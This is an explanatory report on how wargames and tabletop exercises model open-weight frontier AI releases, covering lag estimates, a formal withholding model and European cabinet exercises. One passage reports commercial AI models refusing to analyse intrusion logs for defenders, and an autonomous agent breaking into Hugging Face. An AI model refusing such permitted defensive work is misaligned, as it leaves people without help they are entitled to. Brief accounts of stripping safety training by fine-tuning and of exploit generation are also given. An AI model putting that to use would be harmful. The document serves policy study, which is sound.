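# Modelling the release of open-weight frontier AI models in wargames and scenario exercises

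## Open-weight releases and the exercises that simulate them

Once trained, a large AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Finding the weights is expensive, but copying them costs very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so users can reach the model only through the developer's own service, which the developer can monitor, change or withdraw. An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published by its developer, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

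People often call open-weight models "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, however, that most releases leave out the training data and code, without which nobody can rebuild the model from scratch. Some arrangements fall between open and closed release. For example, some companies let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) without giving them the weights.

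Governments, think tanks and researchers use simulations to rehearse what might happen when someone publishes the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Few of these exercises represent an open release directly. They can now be compared with a small record of real releases, chiefly by two Chinese companies, DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025, and Moonshot AI, which released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

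### What publication changes, and what it leaves alone

A developer cannot take back published weights. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the file can keep using it or post it elsewhere. When the provider of a closed model fixes a flaw, every user gets the fix, but the publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it.

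Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer also cannot observe how people use a model after publishing it, or trace misuse to its source. A closed provider can watch for patterns of abuse and shut accounts. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, developed the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself and so has some interest in not admitting this loss of oversight.

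Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some, such as filters that screen prompts and answers, are separate from the weights, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out. Refusal training changes the weights themselves, but further training can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older Meta model, for under $200 of computing. The survey also notes that other researchers stripped protections from a closed model through its fine-tuning service, so the weakness is not limited to open-weight models.

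Filtering dangerous material out of the training data can still protect a model after its weights are released, because an attacker cannot recover knowledge the model never learned. Bengio and colleagues report that this resists harmful fine-tuning about ten times more effectively than defences added after training. They also note OpenAI's claim that its gpt-oss models, published in August 2025, stayed below the company's thresholds for high capability even after deliberate attempts to fine-tune them for harm. However, a user can still supply the information that was filtered out, for example through a search tool.

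Anyone who downloads an open-weight model still needs hardware to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Lambda, a company that rents out computing power, puts the file at about 1.56 terabytes, or roughly four and a half bits per parameter, and spread a single copy of the model over 16 GPUs, the specialised processors on which such models run. According to Northflank, another hosting vendor, Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for production use and has published no minimum. The model activates only about 104 billion parameters at a time, but the machines must hold all 2.8 trillion in memory, as Dugan (2026) explains in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*. These vendors sell an alternative to owning the machines, so they have no reason to play down the hardware required, but the file size alone rules out an ordinary laptop.

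Tse and colleagues attribute the misuse risk of frontier open-weight models mainly to well-resourced actors. They sort potential users into four tiers: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams able to retrain a model fully, and actors with resources like those of the original developer. A capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for users in the other tiers. Only one team therefore needs the skill to remove the safeguards, but each new user still needs the hardware to run the altered model, unless a third party runs it for them.

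### The arguments for and against

Supporters of open release usually cite cost first. A university or a small company can adapt a finished model, for example to a language that large developers neglect, without paying for the original training. This saving is distinct from low prices. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek, did not price its model as a discount substitute.

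Some critics argue that free models will destroy the investment needed to reach the frontier. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) responds that free models pose little threat to investment if customers keep paying for the best closed models, and that if customers leave, they have decided the premium was not worth paying. The second point is weaker, because customers who are content with a current free model may still want someone to fund the next one.

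Research is perhaps the benefit of open weights that is hardest to get any other way. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, often requires the weights. Outsiders with the weights can also test a developer's claims and attack the model with the same tools a real attacker would use.

Open weights also give users independence from suppliers. A developer's power to withdraw a closed model is a safeguard, but it makes customers dependent on the developer. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its closed models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks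 of Open-Weight Models*. A foreign firm running a downloaded model on its own machines would have kept its access.

Defenders of computer networks make a related case. They can run an open-weight model on their own systems, adapt it, and use it to look for vulnerabilities or respond to an intrusion without sending sensitive data to a supplier. Tse and colleagues accept this benefit but say the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than models improve and attackers obtain them.

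Özcan and colleagues found few direct studies of how large these benefits are. They cite an estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national GDPs in the long run, and they infer that open-weight models may bring something similar. They present this only as an analogy, and the two goods are rather different.

The case against release is that a capability useful to a chemist or a security engineer may also help someone build a weapon or break into a hospital network, and publication gives everyone access at once, with no way to exclude anyone. Informed people disagree mostly about how much harm a given release adds. Bengio and colleagues call this marginal risk, meaning the increase in risk over what existing models and other technologies already make possible. A release that only duplicates what people can get elsewhere adds little, though they warn that a series of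 small increases can still add up to a large one. The added harm also depends on how soon others would have reached the capability anyway.

Evidence on how much risk open-weight releases add remains thin in both directions. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor and act. Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, still describe the added risk over closed models as unclear. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse by July 2025 but declined to read this as proof of safety, which is reasonable given how fast the models improve. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The LLM Mirage*, deny that security risks grow in proportion to the computing power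 used to train frontier language models. If they are correct, the publication of the largest model is a poor place to concentrate attention.

A separate objection concerns trade. In the version that Truth on the Market describes, Chinese companies give models away as part of a national export strategy, which hurts American firms as any dumped product would. This objection would apply even if the models were harmless. When an exercise gives players a Chinese open-weight model, they may therefore be responding either to the trade problem or to the dangers of the model itself.

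### Wargames, tabletop exercises and scenarios

US joint military doctrine, quoted in an essay by Appleget, Kline and Burks, defines wargames as representations of conflict or competition "in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences of those decisions". Players act for opposing or competing sides, and the consequences of their actions must then be determined. This step, called adjudication, is the one that matters here, and it may rest on rules, dice, a computer model or expert judgement. NATO's wargaming handbook similarly calls for player decisions, friction from the game's mechanics, and feedback.

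A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants take official roles, the facilitator presents a crisis, and the group talks through who would do what. The organisers can introduce new events, called injects, but the script need not change in response to what the participants decide. A contributor to CIMSEC, a maritime security site, compares the format to a football team talking through its plays at a chalkboard before practice. Tabletop exercises are good at exposing gaps, such as two ministries that each believed the other had the authority to act.

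A written scenario has no players, so its author decides every move. It can lay out a longer chain of causes than any group could play through in an afternoon, and readers can inspect each link. However, it cannot include a decision that the author did not think of. Many exercises mix these forms, for example by opening a game with a written scenario.

An exercise's purpose matters as much as its format. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, Goldblum and Reddie (2023) distinguish between games for teaching, exploration and analysis. A teaching game makes an idea vivid to its players. An exploratory game brings officials or experts together to see what information they ask for and which options they consider. An analytical game tests a hypothesis, but Goldblum and Reddie argue that running a game once shows only one possible future and gives no grounds for calling it the likely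 one. They also worry that the white cell, the group of non-players who decide what happens between rounds, can push the result towards what a sponsor wants.

They propose running wargames as controlled experiments. To learn whether hypersonic weapons make war more likely, a researcher would run the same crisis many times, with the weapons in some games and without them in others, and assign players at random. To study open weights, a researcher would give both groups of players an equally capable model, with its weights published in one group's games and closed in the other's. Without that comparison, researchers could easily mistake players' alarm at the model's capability for alarm at its release.

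Small changes in an exercise's design can greatly affect its outcome. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a border crisis between two nuclear powers with AI systems as the players. The players kept finding ways out of war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the designers gave that side an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and claim no firm conclusion. They add that small, uncontrolled runs are also the norm in games with human players.

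### Release, theft and rival breakthroughs

Proliferation, the spread of a capability to actors who lacked it, can happen in several ways, and exercises often use one in place of another.

| | Open release | Theft of weights | Rival's independent breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains the model | Anyone with the hardware, allies and defenders included | The thief and whoever the thief supplies | The rival and the customers it accepts |
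| Who knows about it | Everyone, at once | Perhaps nobody for some time | Those whom the rival tells, or who find out |
| Who can still restrict its use | Hosting sites and cloud companies, in part | The thief | The rival, through its own service |
| Can the new holder build a successor? | Not from the weights alone | Not from the weights alone | Probably |

The original developer loses control of model weights whether they are stolen or published. But a thief has good reason to keep the model private, and the victim has a culprit to pursue, whereas a company that publishes its own model may have broken no law. Bengio and colleagues write that a thief would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights.

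A scenario about a rival's breakthrough resembles an open-weight release even less. It tests how governments behave in a race between a few powerful actors, and it is of little use for studying a capability that thousands of people have. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, makes these scenarios harder to separate, since a company might use it to copy a rival's closed model and then publish the result.

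### The choices a designer makes

*Wargame Pathologies*, a study that grew out of discussions between the research organisation CNA and the US Naval War College, divides wargames into elements such as objectives, scenario, database, rules and participants. An open-weight release affects nearly all of them, and the designer decides much of how to model it before play begins.

Exercise designers decide who releases the model and why. A company may publish weights to win customers for another product, a government may encourage the company to publish them to gain influence abroad, and a laboratory may act on principle. The motive determines whether the players have anyone to bargain with. It also matters whether the release is *played*, meaning a participant chooses whether to publish, or *narrated*, meaning the organisers announce it as a fact. In some exercises it is only *implied*, because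 many actors have powerful models but nobody explains how they got them.

Players need to know how the model's capabilities compare with those of the best closed models and what it lets users do that they could not do before. They learn little from a description such as "very capable". Tse and colleagues would add that the relevant capability is what a skilled team can extract after tampering with the model, which may exceed what the developer advertised.

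An exercise that opens with the weights already online leaves out the warning time before release, which is easy to overlook. A government has most to decide in that period because nobody can reverse a release, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) stresses the same point for developers. Moonshot, for example, first offered Kimi K3 through its own service and promised the weights by 27 July, as *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reported at the time. Z.AI moved more slowly with GLM-5.3, having selected security partners test the model before it widened access and finally released the weights.

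The designer must also specify who can run the model. Not every criminal group would have the 16 GPUs needed to run it on the first day, but access wouldn't be limited to states, because people can rent computers.

Some options remain after publication, and a fair exercise would let players try them. Hosting sites can remove copies, and cloud companies can check who their customers are. *You Can't Export Control the Future* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, likewise focuses on cloud services, identity systems and monitoring rather than chips. Licence terms look weaker, since Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. A government can also act against the publisher. According to an article in Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly weighing trade restrictions on Moonshot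 and legal liability for American companies that host Chinese models.

Finally, organisers can assign companies and markets to players or script their behaviour as background. Some wargames settle outcomes through discussion between the players, while others use computer models, dice or cards, as War on the Rocks' *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* explains. If somebody plays the closed developer, they may cut prices, lobby for a ban or publish weights in turn. If the organisers instead announce that technology shares have fallen by a fifth, the fall is an assumption, and the exercise can only show what officials do once they believe it.

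## How long a capability stays closed, and what withholding achieves

Every exercise that includes an open-weight release assumes a lag between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. The lag determines how many months players have to prepare. Estimates from 2026 range from about three and a half to nine months, and they do not all measure the same thing.

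### What the measurements found

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many standard tests (benchmarks) into a single index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch measured how far back it had to go to find a leading model that was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from resampled test results, and treated the open-weight model as level with an older leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the lag rose to six months when Epoch required a strictly higher score. Epoch had earlier estimated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to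 October 2025.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which examines how well two Chinese open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, can carry out cyberattacks. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. A technically minded beginner could solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the eight hardest call for an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

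AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI's headline figure of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them and they contain no defenders who might notice an attack.

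AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so on its evidence the gap had narrowed. It also warns that nobody can infer other capabilities from these results, so the designer of a game about biological weapons or the replacement of office workers would need a separate estimate.

Later measurements point to a longer lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that in October 2026 Z.AI's newer GLM-5.3 matched the cyber scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. In September, the lag was about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

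The figure of nine months comes from a November 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. It says Chinese developers might slow down because the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting advanced processors in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and because American developers had made their models harder to distil. The article cites a September estimate by Mozilla of three to six months and says the gap could grow to nine if the defences against distillation work, but it doesn't explain how it reached that figure. The figure is for Chinese models, many but not all of which are open-weight. Nobody has measured a nine-month gap, but a designer could reasonably use it as the long case in a game.

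### Why the estimates differ

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, and beat the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so there was no lag on that test. Epoch's six-to-seven-month lag comes from a broader cyber index, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes as an aggregate of about fifteen benchmarks, most of them about building working exploits.

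Developers can also tune their models to well-known public tests. Epoch thinks open-weight developers do this more aggressively, since their models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform worse than the originals.

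The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) looked for the first closed model to reach the same score on another index, and found that GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. By then, however, the best closed model scored 60 on that index to GLM-5.2's 51. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, similarly judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cyber at its release but was still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI compared countries instead, and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen.

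All of these estimates give the age of the closed model that an open-weight model has just matched, but players in an exercise need to know how long today's best closed model will stay unmatched. The two figures agree only if progress is steady. In April 2026 AISI saw two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, make some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, and it says its measured lag does not predict when open-weight models will repeat them. Epoch placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight developers had kept to the old trend, four to seven months behind, they would have needed 11 to 14 months to match it. This calculation is rough, but it shows how a designer could choose a well-supported lag and still misjudge how long the model in the game will stay unmatched.

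### What a lag is worth to defenders

AISI calls the lag a preparation time, during which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before others get the same capability without safeguards. Its value depends on how fast defenders work. The following numbers are illustrative.

A developer announces a closed model in month 0. Defenders get access after one month and need six more to repair their systems, so they finish in month 7. Attackers get the capability when an equivalent open-weight model appears. Defenders are exposed from that release until month 7, or not at all if the release comes later. If a rival publishes an equivalent model first, its release date replaces the expected one.

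| Expected lag | Exposure with no rival release | Exposure if a rival publishes in month 5 | Exposure if a rival publishes in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 3 months | 4 months |
| 7 months | 0 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| 9 months | 0 months | 2 months | 4 months |

With a lag of seven months, the defenders finish just in time, and with nine they have two months to spare. If a rival publishes in month 3, all three cases have the same outcome. When one developer withholds a model, defenders therefore gain time only until anyone releases an equivalent. Giving defenders access a month sooner reduces exposure as much as lengthening the lag by a month, and is probably easier for a government to arrange.

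Repairs take effect gradually, not all at once as the example assumes, and a repair can help an attacker. In October 2026 Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The most dangerous period may be the end of a repair, when the fix is public but most machines still lack it.

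### Who withholding delays

In the example, all attackers wait for an open-weight release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, drops this assumption and starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get the capability. A state agency or a large criminal group might steal the weights, distil the model, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. A small hospital has few of these options, so restriction could delay the hospital more than the state agency.

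The model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, labelled S, can look for substitutes while a model is restricted. Distributed defenders, D, are the many people who maintain and protect software. Opportunistic adversaries are low-skilled users whose number grows as access becomes cheaper and easier. A developer already has a dangerous but useful model, and Commey asks which of four release policies would be best for society:

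- controlled access through the developer's own service;
- access for selected defenders first, followed by public release;
- immediate publication of the weights with safeguards;
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions.

Under restriction, S and D each find an adequate substitute after a random time. Commey assumes that the chance of success in the next month is the same however long the group has already searched. The rates are λ_S and λ_D per year, so the average waits are 1/λ_S and 1/λ_D years.

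The next step is the gap between attackers' and defenders' capability under a policy r at time t:

Δ_r(t) = Δ_0 + q_S X_S(t) − (q_D + η n_r) X_D(t)

X_S(t) and X_D(t) are 0 until the group has the capability and 1 afterwards. The gap widens when adversaries gain the capability and shrinks when defenders do. Defenders gain more when the policy reaches many of them, because maintainers in different places know different systems. Harm depends on the gap and on opportunistic misuse:

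H_r(t) = E[h(Δ_r(t))] + m_r

E stands for the expected value, and h is a function that turns the gap into harm and rises ever more steeply, so that a large gap does disproportionate damage. Welfare adds up benefits minus harm over all future time and subtracts a one-time cost:

W(r) = ∫ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r, with the integral running from 0 to infinity

The factor e^(−ρt) gives later years less weight. The remaining symbols and Commey's starting values are as follows.

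| Symbol | Meaning | Starting value |
|---|---|---|
| λ_S, λ_D | Rates at which adversaries and defenders find substitutes | 0.95 and 0.70 a year (average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years) |
| Δ_0 | Capability gap at the outset | 0.05 |
| q_S, q_D | Direct gain in capability from the model | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| n_r | Share of defenders reached | 0.18 controlled, 0.48 selected defenders, 1.00 open |
| η | Extra protection from wide participation | 0.55 |
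| m_r | Harm per year from opportunistic misuse | 0.62 with minimal restrictions, 4% of that under control |
| δ, f | Share of opportunistic misuse that safeguards deter, and share of defensive value they cost | 0.62 and 0.13 |
| b_r | Other benefits per year | 0.08 controlled, 0.17 selected defenders, 0.34 open with safeguards, 0.40 without |
| I_r | One-time cost of being unable to recall the model | 0 controlled, 0.38 open with safeguards, 0.52 without |
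| ρ | Discount rate | 0.35 |

Commey chose these values for illustration and did not estimate them from data.

By the first result, restriction gives adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders exactly when λ_S is greater than λ_D, but meeting that condition does not by itself justify release. Compared with restriction, immediate release raises group i's expected capability after t years by q_i e^(−λ_i t). With the starting values, the gain after one year is nearly equal, at 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. But opportunistic adversaries have almost no substitutes, so they gain nearly the full benefit of the model. If defenders find substitutes quickly, release mainly helps attackers. Commey gives a case in which release adds 0.82 to attackers' capability and 0.22 to defenders'.

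To find when withholding is worthwhile, Commey uses a simpler version in which harm rises in proportion to capability. Controlled access beats open release as long as

λ_S / (λ_S + ρ) < θ

The left side is the share of the discounted future in which sophisticated adversaries have the capability despite the restriction. On the right, θ is how much better control would be than release if these adversaries never found a substitute, divided by the total harm they would do if they had the capability from the start. In symbols, θ = −ρΨ(0)/(αq_S), where Ψ(0) is the welfare of release minus the welfare of control when λ_S is zero, and α is the harm per unit of adversary capability.

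With the starting values, the left side is 0.73, so adversaries would have the capability for nearly three quarters of the discounted future even if the model were withheld. Control is worthwhile only if θ is above 0.73. If opportunistic misuse or the loss from irreversibility is severe enough, θ exceeds 1 and control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. If the other benefits of release are large enough, θ falls below 0 and release is always better.

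Commey also works out the chance that a head start for selected defenders achieves anything. They must deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If they deploy at a rate μ per year and the head start lasts τ years, the probability is

μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

With Commey's μ of 2.5, deployment takes nearly five months on average, and defenders with an unlimited head start would succeed only 72% of the time. Real head starts have been far shorter. Z.AI planned to hold back GLM-5.3 for about two weeks, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. At these illustrative rates, two weeks would give selected defenders a 9% chance of deploying in time.

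In the full model with the starting values, a head start of 1.72 years narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access ranks third and minimally restricted release ranks last. Commey warns against reading the 1.72 years as advice, because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted release in 6.8%. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose for the inputs, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. Controlled access came out best in only 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges but 32.3% with wide ones, almost level with safeguarded release. The assumed benefits of openness affected the results more than the speed of substitution did. Controlled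 access came out best in 31.5% of the cases where those benefits were smallest and 6.5% where they were largest. Two people who agree about attackers could therefore still reach opposite conclusions if they value privacy or competition differently.

One real case supports Commey's concern about defenders. In July 2026 the hosting site Hugging Face was investigating an intrusion into its systems by an autonomous AI agent. The commercial models it first tried refused to analyse logs that contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis, which covered more than 17,000 recorded events, with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Commey notes that nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how quickly a provider could lift them.

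Commey's weakest assumption for a wargame is that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. Commey counts foreign releases among the possible substitutes, but a foreign open-weight release reaches both groups on the same day, and Commey acknowledges that the model rules out such common shocks. The model is better suited to theft and distillation, which help one group at a time. A designer should probably treat a rival's release as an event with a specific date, as in the exposure example.

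### From download to use

Commey also warns against treating the measured lag as the time adversaries need. An adversary who steals a model may have the capability before any open-weight release, while others may download a model and be unable to use it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project by James Zhang at Tsinghua University, describes such differences by rating potential attackers on technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has four or five tiers. On technical skill, attackers in the lowest tier can only type prompts into an existing service, those in the second can run their own model, and those in the fourth can alter the weights. The money tiers run from under $1,000 to over $10 million.

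Kimi K3 shows how these attributes limit access. Its 1.56-terabyte file would need the memory of 20 Nvidia H100 processors, which hold 80 gigabytes each. Zhang quotes a price of roughly $40,000 per processor, so 20 would cost about $800,000, near the top of the middle money tier. Moonshot recommends 64 processors, which would cost about $2.6 million at the same price and fall in the tier above.

Few attackers would need to buy the machines, however. AISI estimated that one long run on its cyber range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for the closed Claude models. An attacker in the lowest money tier could pay for such a run, but the company running the model could watch the account and close it. The high cost of machines applies to attackers who want to run the model privately, without supervision. That cost also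 falls over time. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

Zhang describes two examples that could serve as roles in a game. The first is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has less than $1,000 and access to a university laboratory, and is willing to spend months on a plan. The second is a criminal group of five with between $50,000 and $1 million, good technical skills and a time horizon of at most a week. The researcher already knows the science and would mostly want help with planning, while the criminals know little about their targets and need the model to supply that knowledge.

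The ratings need some care because Zhang puts the researcher in the second technical tier, whose members run their own models, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chat services, which fits the first tier. In a game about open weights, the difference between these tiers determines whether the researcher can use a downloaded model without help.

A designer could give each attacker and defender such a profile and set a delay between the model's release and when that player can use it. The criminals might rent processors within days. The researcher might have to wait until a more skilled team removes the safeguards and someone offers the altered model as a service. Players could try to lengthen the attackers' delays, for instance by making cloud companies check their customers' identities, or shorten the defenders' delays by paying for machines and staff.

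Defenders need profiles as much as attackers do. Commey tested delays of up to nine months between publication and effective use, keeping the other inputs at their starting values. Immediate release with safeguards beat a head start for selected defenders only when defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did. Designers who let every hospital and water company use the model on the day of release are therefore assuming much of the case for openness.

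## European cabinets face an open-weight rival model

Few exercises put an open-weight release at the centre of a crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that did. In each, a government first had to deal with criminals misusing one AI model and then learned that an equally capable open-weight model had appeared.

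RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research institute RAND, developed the exercises with AISI and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played members of a national cabinet in three sessions of 15 to 20 people. RAND also uses the format, called "Day After", to simulate crisis meetings of senior US security officials.

The crisis centred on FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model that criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the second of two turns, the organisers introduced an open-weight competitor with the same capabilities and few safeguards. They narrated its release, since the officials played only the cabinet and had no say in whether anyone published the model.

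Shamir and colleagues' published summary covers the themes of the discussions but not the measures each cabinet chose or how the three countries differed. It is therefore better evidence of what officials worried about than of what they would do.

### The safety report behind the scenario

The organisers based the scenario on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the two projects share people. AISI and Mila provide the safety report's secretariat, and Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, is also an author of the report on the exercises. The exercises can show how officials respond to the safety report's account of the risk, but they are not an independent check on it.

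The first turn resembles what Bengio and colleagues describe as already happening. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. It remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

The second turn is based on two of their findings: nobody can recall open weights, and users can remove the safeguards. Some of their other findings would make the cabinet's position harder still. Companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. Attackers may also be able to study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models, whose providers monitor users more closely. It is unclear who should be held accountable when someone alters an open-weight model and does harm with it. Developers have started to use training methods meant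 to resist tampering, but there is little evidence on how well these work outside the laboratory.

Most of the remedies that Bengio and colleagues list for open-weight models have to be applied before publication, so it is too late for them by the time FlowGPT's rival appears. A developer can filter the training data, give auditors full access, or release the model in stages to progressively larger groups. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations, but they write that developers should assess a model's risks, including what it could do after someone retrains it, before publishing its weights.

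The safety report by Bengio and colleagues puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, but in the scenario FlowGPT's open-weight rival has no lag. This is more plausible because FlowGPT is a European country's national champion. The French developer Mistral does not compete at the frontier, according to *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, a submission by the European think tank CFG. An open-weight model could therefore match a company like Mistral and still trail the American leaders.

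### What the officials discussed

Shamir and colleagues write that one issue dominating all three sessions was when a wave of AI-enabled attacks becomes a national crisis rather than a routine operational problem. Without agreed triggers, participants spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it, and they wanted governments to set escalation thresholds in advance. Players of other cyber games have had similar trouble. CSIS (2025), a Washington think tank, asked participants at the end of each of its games whether they were at war, and got mixed answers. For an open-weight release, a threshold based on the number of attacks would also be reached late, because the publication of the model is an earlier warning.

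To act against FlowGPT's developer, a strategic asset, the cabinet had to admit a failure of governance and accept economic and political damage. It also had no trustworthy way to assess the model's risks and relied on whatever the developer chose to share. Participants wanted independent technical capacity to evaluate AI and regular channels for information from developers. They proposed using public funding and procurement to get that information.

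AISI, one of the organisers, already does such evaluations for the British government. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* describes AISI as an institute designed for operational testing. The exercise therefore produced a finding that suits AISI, but other governments have reached the same conclusion. The European Commission (2026) plans to increase the EU's capacity to evaluate frontier models before release, including for cyber risks.

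Participants' ideas for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the AI model to simulating attacks on vulnerable systems. In the second turn, restricting access to FlowGPT would not protect against its open-weight rival, but simulated attacks would help against both models. Participants also found that national agencies could not decide what to protect first because they had no baseline assessment of how exposed their systems were. Participants wanted systematic reviews of cyberdefence before any crisis.

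Another question was whether to share threat intelligence only within small groups of trusted allies or more broadly, even with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and participants wanted multilateral arrangements that could start quickly. The remaining issues were how to use the crisis to win money and support for lasting reforms, and how to prevent misuse of the open-weight model.

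None of the six priorities that Shamir and colleagues report is specific to open weights. Five (thresholds, cyberdefence reviews, evaluation capacity, targeted public communication and multilateral arrangements) would help with either model. The sixth, information from developers, is mainly useful when the company is within the government's reach. The officials may have thought that general preparation was the right response to an open-weight release, or they may have had no better one.

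### What a government can do about each model

Shamir and colleagues write that the open-weight competitor eliminated the governance leverage available in the first turn. That is right about leverage over the developer, but a government has other options, which the table compares. The last column shows which measures come from the published summary of the exercises. The rest, including most of the detail in the two middle columns, is inference from how closed and open-weight models work.

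| Measure | FlowGPT | Open-weight rival | In the published summary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press the developer | Strong leverage through funding and contracts, at a political cost | Can influence the next release, not this one | Yes, for FlowGPT |
| Suspend access | Developer can close accounts or the whole service | Developer can close only its own service, and copies keep working | Restricting access, yes |
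| Require fixes | One update reaches every user | Users can ignore the new version | Only that safeguards are harder to apply to open weights |
| Get information | Developer has records of use and test results | No central records, but officials can test the model themselves | Yes, for FlowGPT |
| Act through hosting sites | Not needed | Sites can delete copies, but not those already downloaded | No |
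| Act through cloud companies | Rarely needed | Companies can check customers and close accounts | No |
| Harden critical systems | Works | Works | Yes |
| Warn those at risk | Works | Works | Yes |
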